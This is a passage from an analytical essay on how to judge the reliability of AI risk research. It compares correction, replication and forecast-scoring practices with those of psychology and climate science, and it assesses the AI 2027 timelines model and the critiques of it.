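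Climate science has the most elaborate procedure for correcting errors. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035. An outside scientific body then reviewed the panel's practices, and the IPCC (2011) responded by adopting a protocol for handling alleged errors.

Anyone can send a claim of error to the IPCC secretariat. The current leaders of the relevant working group decide whether it deserves action. If they think it does, or can't agree, they consult the chapter's authors, who write an erratum if they accept that they made an error. Otherwise, a small review group examines the text. If the disagreement continues, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who didn't help draft the chapter or lead or write the assessments concerned. If that also fails, the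 IPCC posts a "Contested Erratum", which describes the alleged error and explains that the parties couldn't resolve it. Before posting any erratum, the working group's leaders must check whether it affects the summary for policymakers. Few AI risk groups have a routine for tracing an error's consequences in this way.

The IPCC's procedure for correcting errors is slow. In the most disputed cases, its deadlines add up to eight months, and several steps have no deadline. METR corrected its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 within 11 days of publishing it, without a committee. But that correction depended on METR being willing to make it, whereas under the IPCC's rules an author can't end the process by refusing to admit an error.

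The IPCC's error protocol covers only errors that authors could have avoided with the information they had. Nobody may use it to add later findings or a new interpretation (IPCC, 2024). An auditor of AI risk claims also has to distinguish mistakes from outdated statements.

The IPCC's *Errata* lists every erratum by report and date, including one from 2012 for the panel's 1995 assessment of climate change and one from January 2023 for a much older report on storing carbon dioxide. But the panel tracks complaints internally, so outsiders can't count the claims it rejected or calculate what share of complaints succeeded. *Errata system for CMIP6*, by Levavasseur, Denvil and Ben Nasser, describes a separate service that collects known errors in the shared output of the world's main climate models, so that people who use a dataset can look up its faults.

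### Independent replication

Psychology is far ahead of AI risk research in organised replication. The latest large project, SCORE, covered the social and behavioural sciences and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). As part of SCORE, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Their samples were large enough to give a typical replication a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

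Tyner and colleagues' replications supported the original finding in 49.3% of papers (95% interval 43.8% to 54.7%), and in 49.0% of the 58 psychology papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate depended on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 they applied. They completed replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, partly because some studies cost too much to repeat, and they warn that one failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong.

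The 49% describes statistical findings about people, so it does not apply to AI safety experiments. Researchers can sometimes repeat an experiment on an openly available AI model exactly by running the same code, but outsiders may be unable to repeat work on a company's private model at all.

The closest figure for alignment research is from Navaie's pilot study, where none of the ten papers cited an outside check of its main claim. These ten papers can't show that the typical alignment paper gets less checking than the typical psychology paper. Ioannidis estimated that 4% of psychology papers are replicated, and at that rate a sample of ten would contain no replicated paper about two times in three. A new paper also can't cite a replication that doesn't exist yet. The clearer difference is that psychologists have repeatedly tested large samples of their field's findings and published the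 failure rate, while organised replication in AI safety only began in 2026.

### Checking old projections

Climate science offers the best comparison for long-range forecasts, because some of its projections are now decades old. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because its assumptions about future emissions were wrong. The paper therefore compared both the change in temperature over time and the change in temperature divided by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate.

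Suppose, as an invented example, that a model projected 1.0°C of warming from 2.0 watts per square metre of added forcing. Emissions then grew more slowly than expected, so forcing rose by only 1.6 watts and the temperature by 0.8°C. The projection was 0.2°C too high, but the ratio was 0.5°C per watt in both cases, so the model's physics was right. Hausfather and colleagues counted 14 of the 17 projections as consistent with observations after adjusting for such differences in forcing. They published their data and code, and RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argued that the result should raise confidence that current models are right for mostly the right reasons.

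A good record doesn't carry over to every new model, though. Some models in the next generation responded much more strongly to carbon dioxide than other evidence allowed. In a later post, RealClimate called the spread excessive and argued that official projections should screen out implausible models. This is a useful example of self-correction because the criticism came from inside the field and concerned its newest tools.

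Sea-level projections have done well too. heise online's *Climate change* reports that in 1996 the IPCC gave 8 centimetres as the most likely rise, and satellites have since measured 9. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* calls the projection remarkably accurate. But it underestimated how much melting ice sheets would contribute by 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else by about 1. A forecaster who checked only the total would miss the ice-sheet error, which could matter more in the coming decades.

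AI forecasters could use the same kind of adjustment. Someone who predicts a capability from growth in computing power can specify the relationship in advance, and a scorer can later insert the computing power that companies actually used. If the forecaster didn't state the relationship beforehand, the adjustment only excuses a missed date. AI risk forecasters have been tested more often than climate modellers, over periods of one to four years, but they have no record comparable to the modellers' 14 successes out of 17 on forecasts made decades earlier.

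### Where AI risk communities look better and worse

AI risk communities compare well in their use of public probabilities. Hundreds of people gave numerical forecasts in the AI Digest survey, whereas a psychology paper normally reports a p-value, which isn't the probability that its claim is true. Climate science is closer, because IPCC authors attach defined likelihoods to many findings, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. In AI risk communities, by contrast, named individuals often publish their own numbers, so others can score them.

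Fast open comment is probably another advantage, but the evidence is anecdotal. People with inside knowledge answered Yudkowsky's question about Open Philanthropy in public, while the psychologists who retracted a paper on make-up and testosterone learned of their error from a colleague who contacted them. Machine learning also has open comments at ICLR, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that few people see them and that they carry little weight. They add that a critique in the online journal *Distill* had only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Forum comments on an AI risk paper may also reach few of its readers, especially policymakers who open only the PDF.

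AI risk communities look worse than other fields at organised replication and at keeping formal records of corrections. The contrast with the IPCC is especially clear because its reports, like those of METR or Anthropic, are meant to inform decisions. Machine-learning conferences are nearly as weak, which matters because many AI safety researchers trained in that field and kept its habits.

In the table, "no figure" means that none of the works discussed so far gives one. Somebody may still have counted.

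| Marker | Psychology | Machine learning | Climate science | AI risk communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake logs and admissions | 17% of lost confidence made public, in a survey that included other fields | No figure | Public list of IPCC errata; no rate | A few logs; no rate |
| Corrections and withdrawals | About 1 correction per 100 articles | 1.3% of arXiv papers withdrawn | No figure | No figure |
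| Known errors later corrected | 1 of 24 articles in one journal | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Independent replication | 49% of 58 papers succeeded | No figure; official NeurIPS track from 2026 | No figure | None cited in 10 papers; no success rate |
| Scored forecasts | No figure | No figure | 14 of 17 projections consistent with warming | 77% of "80% sure" ranges correct in one survey |
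| Outside reviews | No figure | No figure | A review led to the error protocol | Several cases; no rate |
| Replies to critics | No figure | No figure | No figure | Examples only |

Most of the table's cells for AI risk communities are empty or contain only examples, and no row has a comparable rate for all four fields. Anyone who ranks these communities above or below another field overall is therefore mostly guessing.

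### Whether a young field deserves a lower standard

Defenders of AI risk research can reasonably ask for patience. Psychologists had been publishing for more than a century before they organised large replication projects. The IPCC, founded in 1988, took 23 years to adopt its error protocol. A field as small as AI safety can't assign 865 people to repeating old experiments, and nobody can yet score a forecast about the 2030s.

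A young field can be excused for having few replications, which take money and staff, and a short forecasting record, which takes time to build. The same excuses don't apply to posting corrections. Adding a dated correction to the top of a report takes an afternoon, and a group founded last month can do it as easily as an old university department. It makes sense to expect the same conduct from a young field as from an older one, while accepting that its record will be less extensive.

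How much replication to expect also depends on how people use the claims. Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the ideal replication rate. Researchers exploring unlikely ideas will produce many false leads, but people who base policy on a finding may need to know that it is highly replicable. A speculative forum post about how AI systems might deceive their users is exploratory. If its author cites the same idea to a legislature as a reason for a new law, the idea needs more checking, even if the field is young.

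Long-range claims can't be checked against outcomes until long after they are made, so readers have to rely more on criticism, replication and open reasoning to expose errors. Climate modellers in the 1970s had no record of successful projections, and readers who trusted them needed another reason, such as physics that other scientists could check. Forecasts of catastrophe from AI have no equally well-tested theory behind them. Readers can reasonably put less confidence in these forecasts because they lack a track record, even though the forecasters can't fairly be blamed for that.

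## Which markers predict reliability

Readers who can't check a long-range forecast have to rely on markers, which makes sense only if the markers predict accuracy. A marker might predict accuracy on claims similar to those already checked, as when a forecaster who predicted this year's AI benchmark results well also does well on next year's. It takes separate evidence to show that the marker predicts accuracy on long-range claims, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. It also takes separate evidence to show that the marker still predicts accuracy once people know that readers reward it and adopt it to look good. Nearly all the existing evidence concerns accuracy on similar claims, and much of it comes from outside AI.

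### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold distinctive views about the far future. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some of the institute's own posts swap the two numbers. Over four months they answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, some with deadlines two years away and others with deadlines at the end of the century. The institute paid bonuses for persuading other participants, but few people changed their minds.

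The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Comments under the announcement give reasons to doubt that these experts are typical. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19%.

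By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
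| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH and other benchmarks.

The experts deserve more credit for being less surprised if the four results were independent. For each result, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, which would strongly favour the experts' view of AI. If all four came from one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, the combined ratio would be closer to 2.5. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth.

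The experts did worse than the superforecasters on technologies that progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Someone who simply expected every technology to advance quickly would have forecast AI well but these climate technologies badly.

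The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups of participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

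Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change also scores well on catastrophes until one occurs. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 20%, a forecaster who always forecast 0% would have an 80% chance of a perfect score.

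Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggested that these medians beat an algorithm that predicts no change, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. A reader predicting next year's benchmark scores might therefore start with a trend line and then consider what a well-known forecaster adds to it.

The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

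### Why the null result is weak evidence

One might conclude that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging AI risk, but a tournament of this size could easily have missed a real relationship. Statisticians use the word "reliability" for the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects lasting differences between people and not chance. When either measure is unreliable in this sense, the correlation that researchers observe shrinks towards zero:

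observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between short-run skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and the statistical reliability is 0.3 for the accuracy scores and 0.8 for the risk estimates. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the tournament. The expected observed correlation is 0.3 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the institute would have missed this relationship about half the time. It would have needed about 360 participants to detect the relationship four times in five.

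A figure as low as 0.3 for the accuracy scores is plausible because luck has a large effect on short tournaments. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses simulations to show that even 100 questions aren't enough to reveal differences in long-term accuracy. For example, suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, one forecaster is always off by 10 percentage points in a random direction, and another by 15. The better forecaster will get the better Brier score only about two times in three on 38 questions, and about three times in four on 100.

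Risk estimates are probably steadier. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests a stable outlook. But when the institute asked members of the public to estimate extinction risk as odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

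The null result makes a strong relationship in either direction unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible, and it could favour either the worried or the unworried. If the observed correlation was zero, its 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.15. With the same illustrative reliabilities, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.31 to 0.31.

Two other features of the tournament could have hidden a relationship. Nearly all the participants forecast much better than the public, and a correlation is harder to see among people of similar skill. Many of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI, and someone's error about the price of hydrogen may be poor evidence about their judgement of AI systems that resist human control.

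Even a strong correlation would not have shown that accurate short-range forecasters are right about long-run risk, because the institute compared their accuracy only with their opinions about that risk. If the best short-range forecasters had all given AI a 10% chance of causing extinction, readers would still have had to assume that skill at two-year questions carries over to questions about the rest of the century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls extending these methods to long-range questions an open problem, and recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away.

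*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for confirming evidence when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. It also fits people who sincerely expect the danger to arrive after the short-range questions close, so the pattern alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

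Participants who were best at predicting others' answers also gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is testing this skill as an early sign of long-range accuracy, since it can be measured without waiting until 2100. But people often assume that others think as they do, which makes their guesses accurate when their own views are typical. A participant with an unusual but correct view would score poorly on this test.

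Very small probabilities are also hard to score. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2013 that nobody had worked out how to score probabilities below 1% in a tournament. To distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1%, a scorer could use 500 independent events. The first forecaster would expect five to happen, and the second would expect none or one. There is no such set of events for human extinction, and the more pessimistic forecasters could not be rewarded if it happened.

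### What predicts accuracy on short questions

The evidence is much better for short-term questions. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence agency IARPA sponsored a forecasting tournament on world events, which showed that past scores can identify people who do well later. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* quotes the finding that superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions over two years, whereas their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. This is consistent with the paper's own simulations, which show that winning one tournament is weak evidence of skill, because the superforecasters had a long record over several.

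How forecasters revise their numbers also helps predict their accuracy. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the less skilled tended to confirm their first answer or make rare, large changes. Frequent updaters also looked up more information. Forecasters who made small updates gained most of their advantage from better initial forecasts, before any revision.

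An assessor can use a forecaster's dated history to count the updates on each question and measure their typical size. One large change is weak evidence against a forecaster, since new results may have justified it, as they perhaps did when Ajeya Cotra sharply raised her time-horizon forecast. Nobody knows whether small updates are a good sign on questions about the 2040s. A forecaster who moves from 20% to 21% to 20% on one of these questions may be weighing evidence carefully or changing the number without good reason.

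### Shared data and predictions of replication

In *Willingness to Share Research Data Is Related to the Strength of the Evidence and the Quality of Reporting of Statistical Results* (2011), Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar examined 1,148 statistically significant results from 49 psychology papers to test whether sharing data, a common form of transparency, goes with fewer errors. Authors who were reluctant to share their data had weaker evidence, and apparent errors were more common in their results. The reluctance was clearest where an error affected whether a result was significant. That looks like a good reason to distrust a group that won't share its data.

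Later researchers couldn't confirm the link between withholding data and statistical reporting errors. Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues (2017), in *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology*, found no relationship in three comparisons. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the 2011 data, repeated the study with a larger set of papers, and found no robust evidence that authors who withhold data make more of these errors. All these studies looked for inconsistencies visible in the printed statistics, so they don't show whether unshared data contain worse mistakes.

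Sharing does make it much easier to reproduce a paper's numbers. As part of SCORE, the large project on the credibility of the social sciences, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, repeated original analyses on the original data where they could. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers tested, 74% gave at least approximately the same result and 54% gave precisely the same one. How much the authors had shared made a large difference:

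| What the researchers had | Approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| A dataset they had to rebuild from public sources | 38% | 11% |

The gap doesn't prove that authors who share their data and code are more careful. Someone who rebuilds a dataset has to guess at choices the paper left out, and a wrong guess can change the answer. Running the original code reproduces any mistakes in it, though a critic who reads the code may find them.

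People can also predict fairly well which findings will replicate. A prediction market lets traders buy a contract that pays, say, $1 if a replication succeeds, so a price of 70 cents implies about a 70% chance. SCORE tested such markets and structured group discussions, in which people assess a claim, exchange reasons and revise their answers. By the best measure for each, the markets were right 78% of the time and the discussion groups 76%. About half of SCORE's replications succeeded, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Choosing the best measure after the fact somewhat inflates both figures, but the advantage over guessing is large.

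Automated predictions were less dependable, and none of SCORE's three machine methods was consistently effective. In a separate public competition run by the Center for Open Science, ten teams predicted whether 132 claims would replicate in the first round, and none beat the score for always predicting 50%. In the second round, which covered 130 claims, the best model from each of the 15 teams beat that score. This gives some reason to expect better tools, but an assessor shouldn't yet let a model decide which AI safety papers to trust.

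A pooled prediction by knowledgeable outsiders is the marker closest to an outside review, though it covers one finding and not a whole agenda. AI risk groups could use it at low cost. A funder could choose 30 recent experiments, open a prediction market on whether each will replicate, and pay a team to repeat ten chosen at random. Traders would need to know that any of the 30 could be chosen, so that they have a reason to study them all.

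In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues found that SCORE's different measures of credibility and repeatability were only weakly related. This is the project's broadest finding, and it is a reason not to rely on a single marker. A paper whose numbers reproduce exactly may still fail to replicate when someone collects new data. Similarly, a group that publishes all its code could be bad at forecasting or choosing research questions.

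### The retracted paper on rigorous practices

In November 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that seemed to provide direct evidence that good practices produce reliable findings. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* reported a replication rate of 86%, far above the usual rate of one half. Protzko and colleagues credited large samples, open methods, confirmatory tests and preregistration (recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data).

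*More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) reports an objection from Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer that the design couldn't show that the practices raised replicability. That would have required a comparison with similar studies that didn't use them. Without one, the high replication rate might have come from the choice of topics or from pilot studies that had already weeded out weak effects. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer add that the project originally planned to study whether merely investigating a phenomenon affects it, not replicability. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the replicability analyses, although they wrote that they had.

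The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice cited misstated hypotheses, missing preregistration, incomplete reporting, and measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024) describes reviewing the paper for that investigation. She had already criticised it on the same blog, so she wasn't a neutral reviewer, but she gives details that others can check. She found only a handful of preregistrations for the pilot studies, and found that the paper used "original discoveries" sometimes for effects from the pilots and sometimes for effects from the later confirmatory studies. Two referees had asked about the pilots before publication.

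The case was embarrassing partly because the authors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which has long campaigned for preregistration and later coordinated much of SCORE. One commenter on the post argued that a great many unretracted papers have the same faults, so the journal had held this one to a higher standard. Jessica agreed that the paper had received unusual scrutiny but didn't think this was unfair. The authors planned a new submission, and the critics disputed the authors' account of why the journal had retracted the first one.

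The retraction removes one prominent piece of evidence that rigorous practices raise replicability, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Support for the claim is about as strong as it was before 2023. The project's openness still did some good, because Jessica could search its public files for the preregistrations and report that most were missing. When an AI risk paper mentions a preregistration, an assessor can likewise take a few minutes to open it, check the date, and compare the planned main outcome with the one reported in the abstract.

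### When people adopt a marker to look good

A marker is informative when good groups show it much more often than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all research groups are careful, and that 80% of the careful groups but only 20% of the careless ones keep a mistake log. A reader who finds a log can be 80% confident that the group is careful. If funders then start asking for logs, the shares might rise to 95% and 85%. A reader who finds a log should then be only 53% confident, though no group has become less careful. Any marker that is easy to copy could lose its value in this way.

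Nuijten and colleagues found that journal policies were extremely effective at getting psychologists to share data, but the papers contained no fewer statistical inconsistencies. This was true even when they compared articles with and without a badge for open practices, which is a nearly pure example of a visible marker. The policies were still worthwhile because they gave critics more data to work with, but readers shouldn't treat the badge as a sign that someone has already scrutinized the paper.

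Scored forecasts are much harder to fake than frequent small updates, provided that someone else picks the questions and keeps the full list, because the forecaster doesn't control the outcomes. A forecaster who learned that readers liked frequent small updates could change every number by a point each week without reading any news.

### The markers ranked by evidence

The markers below are ranked by how well researchers have shown that each one predicts accuracy on similar claims. A few are practices from other fields that an AI risk group could adopt.

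| Rank | Marker | Similar claims | Long-range risk claims | After people adopt it to look good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long record of scored forecasts | Good: top forecasters stayed accurate | No clear link with risk estimates; outcomes unknown | Hard to fake if others choose the questions |
| 2 | Outsiders' pooled predictions of replication | Good: right 76% to 78% of the time | None | Untested, but the group under review doesn't control it |
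| 3 | Frequent small updates | Moderate: one large tournament | None | Untested; easy to imitate |
| 4 | Shared data and code | Mixed: numbers reproduce more often, but no robust link with fewer errors | None | Policies increased sharing but not accuracy |
| 5 | Preregistration and similar practices | Weak: a prominent study retracted | None | Authors can claim it falsely |
| 6 | Number of recorded errors | Ambiguous: nursing and hospital studies disagree | None | Easy to inflate with trivial entries |
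| Unranked | Mistake logs, speed of correction, reviews of agendas, replies to critics | None | None | None |

"None" means that no study discussed here tested the marker for that purpose, though others may have. The top two markers rank close together. A forecasting record has support from a longer tournament, but pooled predictions concern the kind of claim that most research papers make. An assessor should probably give more weight to pooled predictions when judging an experiment and to the forecasting record when judging a forecaster.

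Error counts rank low because, as Edmondson's nursing study suggested, openness can raise them. Most of the markers that AI risk communities are proudest of, including public mistake logs and long replies to critics, are in the unranked row. Even if these markers don't predict reliability, a correction makes one claim more accurate, and a good reply to a critic may contain the argument a reader needs. A reader goes too far only by treating a log's existence as evidence about claims that aren't in it.

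Someone could test whether mistake logs predict reliability by auditing the claims of groups with and without them. Suppose groups with logs get 10% of their claims wrong on average, groups without logs get 15%, and the standard deviation among groups of each kind is eight percentage points. The test would then need about 40 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because so few AI risk organisations keep a log, it would have to include individual writers or research groups from other fields.

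## A worked assessment of the AI 2027 forecast

Until someone runs a test like that, an assessor has to judge one work at a time. AI 2027 is a good example because its authors published dated predictions and the code behind them, and they and their critics have since found errors in both. It has also had more scrutiny than almost any other AI forecast, so its authors may handle errors differently in their less famous work.

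### What AI 2027 claimed in April 2025

The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 as a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company. In March 2027, OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. By the end of that year, its AI systems have automated AI research and become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the story's website within a few weeks.

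When AI 2027 was published, its team considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, but their median forecasts were later. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median at the time as 2028 and Eli Lifland's as 2031. These forecasts are compatible, because someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and no other year more than 15%, can still think that AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

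An assessor must therefore decide which claim to grade: that the story would come true on schedule, that 2027 was a plausible date, or that the medians were right. Critics have mostly attacked the first claim, and the authors have mostly defended the second.

### How the timelines model worked

The simpler of the project's two methods extended METR's time horizons, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic guessed six weeks. They put the current doubling time at 4.5 months.

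The model then had to assume how the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and most of the remainder to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

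Going from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 73 months, which gives a date in 2031. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 37 months, which gives 2028. The choice of curve alone therefore changes the date by three years. The model's assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research then brought both dates forward.

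With Lifland's settings, this method gave a median of August 2027 for the superhuman coder. The second method started from a forecast of when AI would reach a high score on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, and added guesses about how long the remaining obstacles would take. Its median was December 2028.

### titotal's critique of June 2025

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi wrote that everyone agreed it was high quality, and praised titotal for sharing the code behind the graphs.

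titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve. As n grows, the formula above approaches T / (1 − d), which is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The curve therefore predicts an infinite time horizon by about January 2029, even if AI could manage only tasks of a few nanoseconds at the start. titotal found little argument for choosing this curve over others. With only 11 data points from METR, another curve with equally few adjustable numbers fitted just as well, but it predicted a time horizon of a few months in 2030 where the project's type of curve predicted infinity.

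The model also gave absurd results when titotal ran it backwards. It implied that AI tools had slowed AI research to about 0.6 times its normal speed in 2022, although the forecasters believed the tools had helped slightly.

Two further objections were about presentation. The project had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used the forecasters' estimates of when AI would reach the top score, which differed from the curve. titotal first wrote that the project had left these estimates out of its write-up, then withdrew that charge when Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed out where the estimates appeared. The other objection was that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted time horizons had not come from the model.

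Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment soon afterwards. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model well, and they dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They also awarded titotal $500 under a bounty programme they had advertised for critics. Lifland apologised for not announcing an updated model he had put on the website earlier that month, which replaced the April medians with 2029 and 2030.

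The comment originally said that titotal's points would not significantly change the authors' overall median, but Lifland later added a note that they plausibly would.

### FutureSearch's dissent

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-wrote the timelines forecast but disagreed with its partners. Its median for the superhuman coder was 2032, and the project printed that forecast on the same graph as the earlier ones. In a review of AI 2027 six months later, FutureSearch (2025) described its forecast as about three times as long as the other forecasters'. That is right for the August 2027 median, but it is closer to twice as long as the December 2028 one.

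The review, written in October 2025, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just explained why he expected coding agents to take much longer. Asked about the bottlenecks, he answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch's dissenting forecast seemed strong at the time, and its case soon improved because the project's next model gave almost the same date. Progress in coding then sped up in early 2026. Neither forecast can be scored until a superhuman coder arrives or 2032 passes.

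### What the authors conceded and rejected

The full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, appeared in December 2025. It traces the absurd backward results to a programming mistake. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers:

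√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to take the mean of the extra speed alone, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

At the halfway point, AI research in the model was therefore running more than 60% faster than he intended. Fixing this made the median nine months later. Another critic, Peter Johnson, also received $500. The changes that Johnson and titotal prompted, along with a few the authors made on their own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

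The forecasters found a second bug in the code for the shared graph. According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon would get 15% easier, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. The resulting curve rose too fast in 2025. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had compared new AI models with this curve and called the match evidence for AI 2027. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* apologises for the bug but argues that it understated the forecasters' case, since the model's own central path was lower in 2025 and the new results would have looked even better beside it. That is probably true, but the new results were mainly evidence that time horizons were doubling quickly. As the reply acknowledges, they were little evidence of whether the doubling times were getting shorter.

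The forecasters did not concede on the superexponential curve, and now think they should have given it more than 45%. METR measures a task by how long humans need for it, so an AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also argue that long tasks share the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one should take less progress than going from one minute to two.

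The argument from infinity supports faster growth eventually, but doesn't show when it begins. Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial when time horizons reach weeks or months. The April model's superexponential case applied it from 15 minutes onwards, and the forecasters concede in their reply that, by Lifland's own estimates, the curve is too aggressive at short horizons. When titotal complained about the effect of the starting value, they answered that a much lower starting horizon should come with a longer doubling time. That is reasonable, but users of the model had to know to change both numbers.

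They also rejected titotal's view that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model. They argued that someone choosing whether to start law school has to assume something about AI, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. This is a fair answer to anyone who would ignore AI forecasts altogether, but a weaker defence of this particular model, since correcting it changed its forecast by more than two years.

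The strongest of titotal's points concerns the superexponential curve. The reply to it scores 2 on the engagement scale, which is enough for a point that remains undecided. The response on the graph scores 4 because AI 2027 revised the graph on its website and marked the change there.

### Three new forecasts in eight months

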